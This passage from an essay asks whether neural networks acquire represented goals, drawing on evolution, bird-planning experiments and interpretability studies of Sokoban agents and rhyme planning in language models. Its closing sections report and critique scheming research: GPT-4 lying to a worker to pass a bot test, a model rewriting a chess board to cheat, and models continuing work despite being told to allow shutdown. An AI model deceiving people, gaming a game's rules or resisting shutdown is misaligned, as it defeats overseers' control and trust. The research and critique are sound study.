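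Turner later put the same probability at 0.2, which allows a ratio of up to 5. He imagined an ancestor who wanted only the pleasant feelings that come from eating bread, having sex or watching the birth of his son. Doing those things was usually the best way to get those feelings in the ancestral environment, so this man might have left as many descendants as someone who cared about the bread and the son. Vivek Hebbar, another participant, asked whether such a man would sacrifice himself for his children when that would help his genes. Turner thought the man probably would not, and counted this as perhaps one bit of evidence, or a factor of two, against his own point. Doubling his 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the limit from 5 to 2.5.

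Neither man had measured anything, and they disagreed about what selection could do to brains, not about networks. Parents sometimes die for their children, so I expect the right figure is above 0.2, though I can only guess how far above. Christiano also thought the evidence was weaker still when applied to networks, and should change the odds by less than 10 per cent, because reinforcement learning in brains differs in so many ways from reinforcement learning in networks.

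The exchange does not settle whether networks have represented goals. A network that plans how to get reward has a represented goal, and so does one that plans how to get diamonds.

### A worked example

We can apply the same method to goal realism's causal claim. One hypothesis is that selection usually produces represented goals in large-brained animals that live in varied conditions, and the rival hypothesis is that it rarely does. The evidence is that humans have such goals. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the calculation works.

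Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that humans would have represented goals if selection usually produces them, and a 0.2 probability if it rarely does. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.2 = 4.75. Someone who starts at even odds should then give the first hypothesis a probability of:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 83%

If we replace 0.2 with 0.8, the ratio drops to about 1.19 and the result to 54 per cent. The starting point matters too:

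| Probability of human goals if selection rarely produces them | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.75 | 83% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 54% | 12% |

These results are about selection, and we still have to get from there to networks. The reasons for and against are those that arose in comparing the two processes, such as the variety of a network's tasks and the lack of a narrow genome. Suppose they leave a 50 per cent chance that whatever holds for selection also holds for training. If it does not, the human case tells us nothing about networks, and someone who began at even odds should stay there. The overall probability that training usually produces represented goals is then:

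(0.5 × 83%) + (0.5 × 50%) ≈ 66%

With the weaker figure of 54 per cent, the same step gives 52 per cent, which is too small a change to matter much. If the chance that the human case carries over to trained networks is only one in ten, even the stronger figure gives no more than 53 per cent.

Ngo objects to calculations like these in general. He argues that a person's probability for a complicated claim is a lossy summary of several conflicting models, and that ordinary probability handles partial hypotheses badly because several can be true at once. "Selection usually produces goals" is a partial hypothesis, since it may be true of mammals but false of insects. I would not defend the figure of 66 per cent, but the calculation helps show that we need an argument about how likely humans would be to have goals if selection rarely produced them.

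The sums are only about frequency. The claim that a process without foresight *can* produce represented goals needs one real case and no arithmetic.

### Only a planner could ask

Our species is not a random draw from everything that selection has made. Anyone who wonders how often selection produces planners must be able to pursue a question, so they will belong to a planning species however rare such species are. Even if goals were rare, it would therefore not be a remarkable coincidence that our species has them, and a reader can't use that supposed coincidence to defend the figure of 0.2.

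Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this problem for intelligence in general. They question an argument they find in the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom compare two universes. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, this takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Every civilisation in either universe will find that evolution produced its intelligent ancestors. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

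In the worked example, the effect makes both probabilities about 1, because anyone asking the question almost certainly belongs to a species that can plan, whether selection produces planners usually or rarely. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so starting odds that were even stay about even.

Not all philosophers accept this reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

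According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers of some relevant kind. Everyone created after heads is in the first ten rooms, compared with only 1 per cent of those created after tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you learn your room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the number cancels this advantage, leaving even odds.

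Under the first assumption, the fact that we evolved does not by itself favour either universe. Under the second, the self-indication assumption, it favours the universe with easy intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because that universe contains so many more observers like us. Someone who holds this assumption could therefore call the human case overwhelming evidence about frequency. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a person should keep betting on easy intelligence even if all the other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable. If they give any chance at all to a world with infinitely many observers like us, they must also become certain of it. I would not want a forecast about networks to depend on an assumption with those consequences.

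The observer selection effect guarantees that some humans can plan, but not that nearly every child learns to. If training resembles lifetime learning more than it resembles evolution, the relevant cases are the billions of human brains that have learned to plan, in places as different as forager camps and cities. These cases are strong evidence about how often human brains acquire represented goals. But the brains all share one inherited design, so they aren't independent tests of what learning does in general.

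### How many lucky steps?

The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. Many people each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only from those who succeed. One lock takes a hundred hours on average and another takes one hour. Among the people who succeed, each of these two locks will have taken perhaps a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. So we cannot tell how hard a step in our own evolution was from how long it took.

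The habitable time left after intelligence evolves is more useful for estimating how many hard steps were needed. A hard step is one that would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable life. The time left should be about as long as the typical gap between hard steps, and Earth may have about a billion habitable years left. If intelligence had required hundreds of hard steps, nearly all the planets where it evolved would have had very little time to spare. Even with seven hard steps, it would have evolved as early as it did on Earth on only about a fifth of those planets. The model also makes it very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

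This counts against the idea that the human ability to plan came from a long run of lucky accidents, though one or two very lucky ones remain possible. The physicist Brandon Carter, who developed the model, was more pessimistic about the same dates. Intelligence took about four billion of the roughly five and a half billion years available, and he took the closeness of those figures as a sign that it never evolves on most such planets.

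### Planning in other lineages

Observers will always find planning among their own ancestors, but they need not find it in crows. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, which humans did not need in order to evolve. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours, finding it here makes the second answer a hundred times as likely as the first. Planning that evolved separately from ours would be the same kind of evidence.

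Some animals look promising as independent evidence. Octopuses use tools, though their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

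Shared ancestry weakens the evidence from clever animals such as octopuses, crows and elephants. They all inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and nervous systems of this kind may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve. Eyes, similarly, evolved along many separate lines, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible interpretations of these animals' intelligence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist, or it may be a hard step beyond the level of a crow. Or our common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which we observe because only such brains lead to observers. If the last possibility is right, we can learn little from crows about how often other starting points would lead to planning.

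Before any of this matters, we need to know whether the birds plan.

#### Scrub-jays and breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby and her colleagues published two experiments with California scrub-jays, which store food and recover it later. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On six successive days each bird had access to one of two compartments. For the first two hours of the morning, one compartment always contained food and the other never did. The food was powdered, so the birds could not store it. On the sixth evening the birds received whole items for the first time and could store them in either compartment. Eight birds stored an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment that never had food in the morning and 5.4 in the other (p = 0.02), according to the review *Time in mind*. In the second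 experiment each compartment offered a different food in the mornings, and the birds preferred to store in each compartment the food it had lacked.

One simple explanation is that a bird remembers where it stored food, finds when it recovers the food that the choice was a good one, and repeats it. That may explain some other experiments, in which jays stored food several times, but it cannot explain these two, because the birds had only one chance to store food and so had no earlier result to learn from.

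The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may instead tend to store a food wherever they have not previously found it. This would spread their supplies and protect them from a thief that raids one place. A bird with this tendency would put nuts in the room where it got no breakfast without thinking about tomorrow. It would be following a heuristic, as the wasp does with her cricket, though a more sophisticated one.

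Amodio and colleagues designed a test to separate this heuristic from planning, using nine Eurasian jays, a related species. Over nine days the birds visited three compartments in rotation, while the food alternated daily between two kinds of nut. For example, a bird might find peanuts in compartment A on days 1 and 7 and macadamia nuts there on day 4. If both patterns continue, A will have macadamia nuts on day 10, so a planner should store peanuts there. A bird that follows Shettleworth's heuristic should store macadamia nuts, because it has found them in A less often than peanuts. A second experiment alternated between food and no food instead of two kinds of nut.

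In both experiments, the best description of the jays' behaviour was that they spread their food evenly over the compartments, which fits neither hypothesis. I don't think this refutes Raby's result. Following two overlapping cycles is much harder than learning that one room never has breakfast, so a bird that can't follow them could still plan for tomorrow.

Other results are mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays did not pass the breakfast test, and that some experiments on planning in animals failed to replicate. Several groups have also tested whether animals can prepare for a need they do not currently have, such as future thirst. Squirrel monkeys succeeded, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* mentions that the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael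 Corballis disputed a claim that scrub-jays can do this. They argued that the birds had not anticipated a future desire, because the birds did not prefer to store the food that would later become more desirable.

#### Ravens and bottle caps

A 2017 study of ravens by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath seemed to avoid the special difficulties of food-storing, since ravens do not naturally use tools or trade with people. According to Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, the ravens first learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to get food, and to exchange a bottle cap for food with a person. They also learned that some other objects were useless. Later they had to choose between the useful object and three useless ones, and could use their choice only after 15 minutes or, in another experiment, 17 hours. Random choice would have been right 25 per cent of the time.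 In two further experiments the options also included a small piece of food, which lowered the chance level to 20 per cent. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than expected by chance and were nearly perfect by the end.

Lind simulated the experiments with a program that cannot imagine the future. In his model, anything that regularly comes before food acquires some value. He set the value of the good food at 6, and had each exchange move a thing's value a fifth of the way toward the value of what follows it. If we ignore some small deductions, the first successful exchange raises the value of the person who takes the cap from 0 to 1.2. The second raises it to 2.16, and the cap, which comes before the person, acquires a value of 0.24. After 35 exchanges, the number the ravens had in training, both are worth almost 6. The small piece of food on the tray is worth only 2, so the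 simulated raven ignores it and picks up the cap.

The simulations reproduced the main pattern in the ravens and in an earlier experiment with bonobos and orangutans. They underestimated how well the ravens performed with the stone, perhaps because the birds had years of experience with objects and people. A simpler model, in which only the food itself can reinforce an action, did not reproduce the pattern at all. Lind concludes that we cannot rule out associative learning as a full explanation. This is a weaker claim than saying that the ravens do not plan. If associative learning and planning predict the same choices, his simulations are not evidence against planning.

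Outcome devaluation could distinguish the two. An experimenter could make the ravens sick of the food they get for the cap, then offer the cap again without allowing any exchange. A raven that values the cap itself should still take it, while one that takes it to get food should lose interest. Lind recommends tests without reward for a similar reason, since the ravens kept earning food throughout the experiment and could keep learning from it. Adams and Dickinson's rats passed a test of this kind decades ago. But rats are mammals, so the ability may come from an ancestor they share with us.

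Another approach makes the right object depend on a particular future event. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed crows an apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later the crows chose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that they could reach the apparatus. If different apparatuses require different tools, a crow cannot succeed by always picking the tool it has learned to value most. But it might still have learned heuristics that match each apparatus to an object. Boeckle and colleagues conclude that the crows planned, but say there is no consensus among researchers on whether animals plan for specific events.

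#### What disputed experiments are worth

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on how certain we are about the birds' mental processes. In another invented example, the probability that planning would have evolved separately in some bird is 0.8 if selection usually produces planning and 0.1 if it rarely does. If we knew that ravens or jays planned, the ratio would be 8, and a 50 per cent probability that selection usually produces planning would rise to 89 per cent.

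But we have only the experiments. Say that birds which plan would produce results like these with probability 0.9, and that birds which do not plan would still produce them with probability 0.6, through heuristics and acquired values. The results then have these probabilities:

if selection usually produces planning: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.84

if selection rarely produces planning: (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.63

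The ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.33, which raises a probability of 50 per cent only to 57 per cent. Planning in birds would therefore be much better evidence than planning in humans, but the experiments so far are only modest evidence that birds plan. If ravens clearly passed a devaluation test, that would be stronger evidence of planning than several more studies in which they choose the right tool.

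### Using humans to point to a mechanism

Some people who compare AI with human evolution do not intend the human case as strong evidence. They use it to introduce a claim about training, which they then argue for directly. Similarly, the chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the idea that benzene is a ring, but chemists accept the ring because of experiments on benzene.

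The human case might lead someone to notice that when conditions vary widely, working out a response can take fewer resources than storing one for every situation. Hubinger and colleagues' model of planners and heuristics is a direct argument for this, and its strength doesn't depend on the human case. The observer selection effect therefore cannot weaken it, and the difference between a genome and a set of weights can do so only where it changes one of the model's quantities.

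One writer did not find evolution a useful comparison and offered learning within a human lifetime instead. He imagined a designer who builds humans on the savanna because she wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pleasure from sugar and pain from injury, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. They end up caring about tattoos, video games and the position of Jupiter, and some take drugs to change the drives she gave them. The designer corresponds to a programmer, and a human lifetime to a training run. The story doesn't establish how likely such results are. Someone who expects them has to show that the learner can form new goals from simple rewards and that it will later have options its designer did not foresee.

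Critics have two reasonable complaints about this use of analogy. The first is that people sometimes present human evolution as a reason to expect a certain result, then call it only an illustration when someone points out a difference between evolution and training. If the human case is only an illustration, withdrawing it should leave their confidence unchanged. The second is that even a little direct knowledge of networks makes the comparison unnecessary. Supporters answer that nobody yet knows enough about networks for this to be true of every question, which is fair for questions that experiments on networks have not addressed.

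Someone who uses the human case in both ways also has to avoid counting it twice. Suppose she decides that varied tasks favour planning in both brains and networks, and so raises from 50 to 80 per cent the chance that the human result carries over. In the worked example, this raises her overall estimate from 66 to 76 per cent. If she then raises that estimate again because a network's tasks are varied, she is using the same reason twice.

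## Checking the expectation against trained networks

Researchers now know enough about a few networks from direct study that they don't need to compare them with humans. If the human case is a good guide, a network trained on varied tasks should contain states that represent outcomes and steer its choices, probably alongside many heuristics.

The early evidence came from behaviour alone and was hard to interpret. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels largely corrected this, which supports the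 view that developers can influence what a network learns by choosing its training data.

The CoinRun agent became a standard example of a network with the wrong goal, but it may not have had a represented goal. An agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level would run past the coin, and so would one that followed the rule "move right and jump over obstacles". We had the same difficulty with the animal that overate in the sweetshop. To find out which kind the CoinRun agent was, someone would have to examine the network's internals.

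### Reading a state and changing it

For each input, every layer of a network computes a list of numbers called activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. Researchers often study activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. If a probe can predict an agent's move five steps in advance, the activations contain information about that move.

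However, the network may not use this information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later numbers, even though counting in twos takes no planning. A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes as expected. Like outcome devaluation, this test changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, but it acts directly on the internal state.

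### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network on this game for 250 million moves. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Its memory was laid out like the board, and it ran three rounds of calculation before each move.

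The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. On some levels an early path was blocked, and after further calculation the network replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before starting, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more closely.

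Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. To the activations for squares on the short route, they added the pattern that the probes had learned for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the right direction. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar size. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and another 200 to test the route of a box:

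| Layer edited | Agent's route: learned pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, but the learned ones did much better on average. The network therefore uses the plans that the probes detect. The edits changed only how the agent reached its goal, though, since it still had to bring every box to a target.

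Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a network of the same design. Its memory has 96 channels, each a map of the board, and 59 of them store the paths that the agent and the boxes will take. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous move cut the rate of solved levels by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by only 11 per cent. To control for the number of channels erased, they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the rate by 41 per cent.

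They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. The weights extend paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and removes the last few steps. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This network builds its options partly by working backward from the outcome, whereas Belrose and Pope's hospital planner could only choose among proposals from a language model.

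I think this is enough to say the network represents "boxes on targets" as a goal. Some channels mark where the targets are, and these locations affect the agent's moves because the network builds paths from them. An even better test would be to make those channels mark an empty square as a target and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

The network's goal differs slightly from what training rewarded. The agent loses 0.1 points per move, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the path channels do not record length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the two ends of a shorter path meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. They call the network a mesa-optimiser, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and describe the mismatch as benign. The preference for short routes is part of how the network finds routes, so this network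 mixes goals with skills, much as Millidge expected, and shows no sign of a goal slot.

This network had no human plans to copy during training, so it supports step 4 of the argument from human planning (that gradient descent can produce represented goals) without any appeal to evolution. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Its designers chose a memory shaped like the board and repeated rounds of calculation, both of which suit planning. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

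*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that many different internal arrangements can produce the same goal, so a probe has nothing consistent to find. The Sokoban work also answers part of this objection. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks that started from different random weights, and found the same kinds of path channel and the same way of extending paths in all of them. Networks with other designs might still solve the puzzle differently.

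### Words chosen ahead of a rhyme

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, so rhyming poems are a natural test of whether they look ahead. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's next line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers used a second network to split the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

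When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The earlier words changed too, so that the line described the man's hunger as a powerful habit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. A state that represented a future word therefore affected both that word and the words leading up to it, which makes it a represented goal, though it lasts for only one line. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some plans.

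Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the Plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected lines ending in that sound and averaged the model's activations at the end of the line. They then added the difference between two of these averages to the model's activations while it completed a couplet. Without steering, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

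Maar and colleagues tested whether models prepare for a line's ending while writing its middle. They removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to supply a new final word. If the model had written the middle without regard to the rhyme, the new word should rhyme with the missing first line only by chance. In every model, it rhymed more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights.

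Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They say a model is planning only if an internal state causes it to produce a particular word later and to write earlier text that suits that word. One of their tests begins "Someone who handles financial records is". A model must write "an" before "accountant", and only the models with at least 14 billion weights did this reliably. Suppressing features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and in models that had wrongly chosen "a", boosting those features often corrected the mistake. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to reach it.

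The two teams may disagree because they applied different standards. A slight tendency to write toward a rhyme could produce more rhymes than chance would, even if no mechanism works back from a chosen word. It also matters that Maar and colleagues often steered at the last word of the first line, because a change there might alter only the sound that the second line has to match. A writer can know that a line must rhyme with "fright" long before choosing "night" as its last word.

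*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separated these two possibilities by comparing the last word of the first line with the line break after it. In large models from three families, a probe at the line break could recover a good deal about the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B. It did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the same replacement at the last word worked well. These two models had information about the coming rhyme at the line break but apparently did not use it there.

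The experiment used only five pairs of poems, with 20 attempts for each, so the true figure for Gemma could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 per cent. But the difference between Gemma and the other two models is much too large to be due to sampling. Someone using only probes would have concluded that all three models plan at the line break.

### A goal square that researchers can read

A rhyme is a small goal that the model sets for itself as it writes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a goal given in instructions. The researchers gave grids made of text characters to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model that reasons in text before it answers. The model had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, with varying numbers of walls.

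The agent behaved much as one would expect if it wanted to reach the square but had limited ability. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids, among more walls and farther from the goal, while rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. But when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, it still picked up the key 17 per cent of the time, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were toward the key.

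The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It marked the true goal square as the goal between 83 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the type of grid, but it often marked nearby squares as well. Of the model's wrong moves, 58 per cent would have been right if the decoded grid had been the real one. The researchers infer that many failures came from false beliefs about the grid and not from a lack of interest in the goal. The strength of that inference depends on the probe's accuracy, because some wrong moves may fit an inaccurately decoded grid by chance.

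The researchers could decode this goal from the model's activations, but they did not show that changing it changes behaviour, and they describe their results as largely correlational. The text given to the model already showed where the goal was, so we would expect the activations to contain some trace of it. It would be much more informative to shift the decoded goal to another square and watch where the model went. If the model walked to the new square, it would be using the state that the probe reads to choose its moves. If it still walked to the old one, the probe would have found a record of the instructions that the model does not use for this purpose.

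Reasoning in text makes the probe results harder to interpret. After the model had reasoned about its next move, the probe's accuracy on the grid fell from 75 to 60 per cent. A second probe, used to decode the model's plans, became better at predicting the next move (54 per cent, up from 40) but worse at predicting the next four together (9 per cent, down from 13). The researchers suggest that the model shifts its focus from the whole grid to the immediate choice. The model could also leave part of its plan in the text it has just written, which it can reread.

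### Goals copied from people

Language models learn from text written by people, who have goals and often write about them. A model could plan because people do, rather than because a training process without foresight tends to produce planners. The useless keys may be a small example. The researchers suspect that the model learned a strong association between keys and goals from its training data, since many games require players to collect keys.

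If a language model acquired its goals by imitating people, it is not a second independent case of goals arising, just as two crows that inherited planning from one ancestor are not two independent cases of planning evolving. Agents such as the Sokoban player are a cleaner test because they start from random weights and learn only from a game. They should count for more than language models in estimating how far the human result carries over to training.

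Imitation is a problem for claims about where a network's goals come from, but not for the claim that it has goals. The "rabbit" feature steered Claude 3.5 Haiku's line even if the model learned the technique from poets who choose their rhymes first. A network can also imitate text in more than one way. It can reproduce the ending of a familiar couplet from memory, but to continue a new one as a poet would, it may have to do some of the planning that the poet did.

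It is also unclear whose goals a language model has. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare such models to an accomplished actor who can play an autocrat, a gangster or a fraud and improvise in unscripted scenes. The gangster will break a rival's legs on stage, but we learn nothing from this about what the actor wants or how he will behave at home. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model can take on many roles and has no identity of its own behind them, so they doubt that a word such as "pretending" applies to it.

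A character's goals can be real even if the model is like an actor playing a role. An actor improvising as a gangster has to keep in mind what the gangster wants and work out how he would get it. If a model does the same, and the result determines which emails it sends or which files it deletes, then the character's aim is a represented goal for as long as the role lasts. Those actions can do the same harm whether the goal belongs to the model or the character.

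A goal that belongs to a role should disappear when the role changes, while one that training has built into the network more generally should remain. Researchers could have a model play several unrelated characters, give each the same opportunity to gain access or avoid retraining, and see whether the model pursues the same goal in every case. They could also look for an internal state that represents this goal under every character, then suppress it. Scheming against trainers seems to require a goal that persists from one conversation to the next, or a character that the model plays nearly all the time.

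### Long tasks and what behaviour can show

Newer models can complete much longer tasks than finding a square on a grid. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. The May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, though METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above that length.

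The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. But to finish work that would take a programmer two days, a model has to take many steps that make sense only in light of the result, and recover when some of them fail. A store of fixed responses is not a plausible explanation, because there are too many possible situations to store a response for each, in a model or in a brain. The figures therefore make it hard to deny that models show goal-directed behaviour over long tasks.

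They do not show how much of this behaviour comes from a goal represented in the network. The model rereads its instructions at every step, usually with its own notes. It could complete a long project through a series of short decisions, each prompted by the latest error message and a written list of remaining tasks. Part of the goal would then be in the list. Some of the tasks may also resemble ones the model practised in training.

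*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes further difficulties with any attempt to infer goals from behaviour. Suppose we say that a mouse wants cheese if its moves fit the hypothesis that it is trying to get some. In a maze with no cheese, every move fits equally well. If the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, wandering at random looks the same as wanting to reach the hole. And a mouse that never reaches the cheese may want it but be bad at mazes. A time horizon has this last limitation too, because a model can fail at a task either because it lacks the ability or because it is pursuing something else.

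The same work raises a problem like Fodor's about the frog, since a mouse that runs to the cheese may want any food, or something yellow. In real settings, other agents also respond to what the agent does, which soon makes the calculations unmanageable. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and recommends watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. I think this goes too far. Editing the Sokoban network's plan changes its route, and that is not a matter of opinion even if we are unsure whether the network wants boxes on targets or on squares of a certain colour. But the argument is a good reason to state a claimed goal narrowly and say which alternatives an experiment has ruled out.

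An experiment modelled on outcome devaluation could rule out some other explanations for behaviour that looks goal-directed. An agent might be halfway through a long report for a client when a message appears among its files saying that the client has gone out of business, with no instruction attached. An agent working for the outcome should stop or ask what to do, while one following a routine would finish the report. The test is simpler in one respect than with rats, because the network's weights stay fixed and no reward can retrain it during the test. But a language model has read about many people who stopped work when a client failed, so it might stop because that is how such stories usually continue. To tell the difference, researchers would have to combine the test with changes to the model's internal states.

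Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the research on scheming has neglected simpler explanations of this kind. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he later counted the signs in recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim begged for an orange with 16 signs in no particular order.

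They find the same faults in studies of AI: too many anecdotes, too few controls, no clear account of what would count as scheming, and language that assumes intentions. In an often-cited story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test designed to keep out computer programs, but a researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, one model rewrote the board in 74 per cent of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. The study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might have been bad moves.

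The studies of networks' internal states address some of these criticisms better than others. Bush and colleagues used random edits as a control, and Ma and Rui checked that their probes could not predict equally far ahead in ordinary prose. The first evidence about rhymes was more like a collection of striking examples, but other teams later tried to measure the effect in models that anyone can examine.

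Summerfield and colleagues ask for better tests because they take the danger of scheming seriously, and they do not claim that it is impossible or even unlikely. In some experiments on whether models resist being shut down, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to let itself be switched off, and the model sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues propose giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as often between two desserts, its behaviour in the shutdown experiment is no evidence that it wants to stay switched on.
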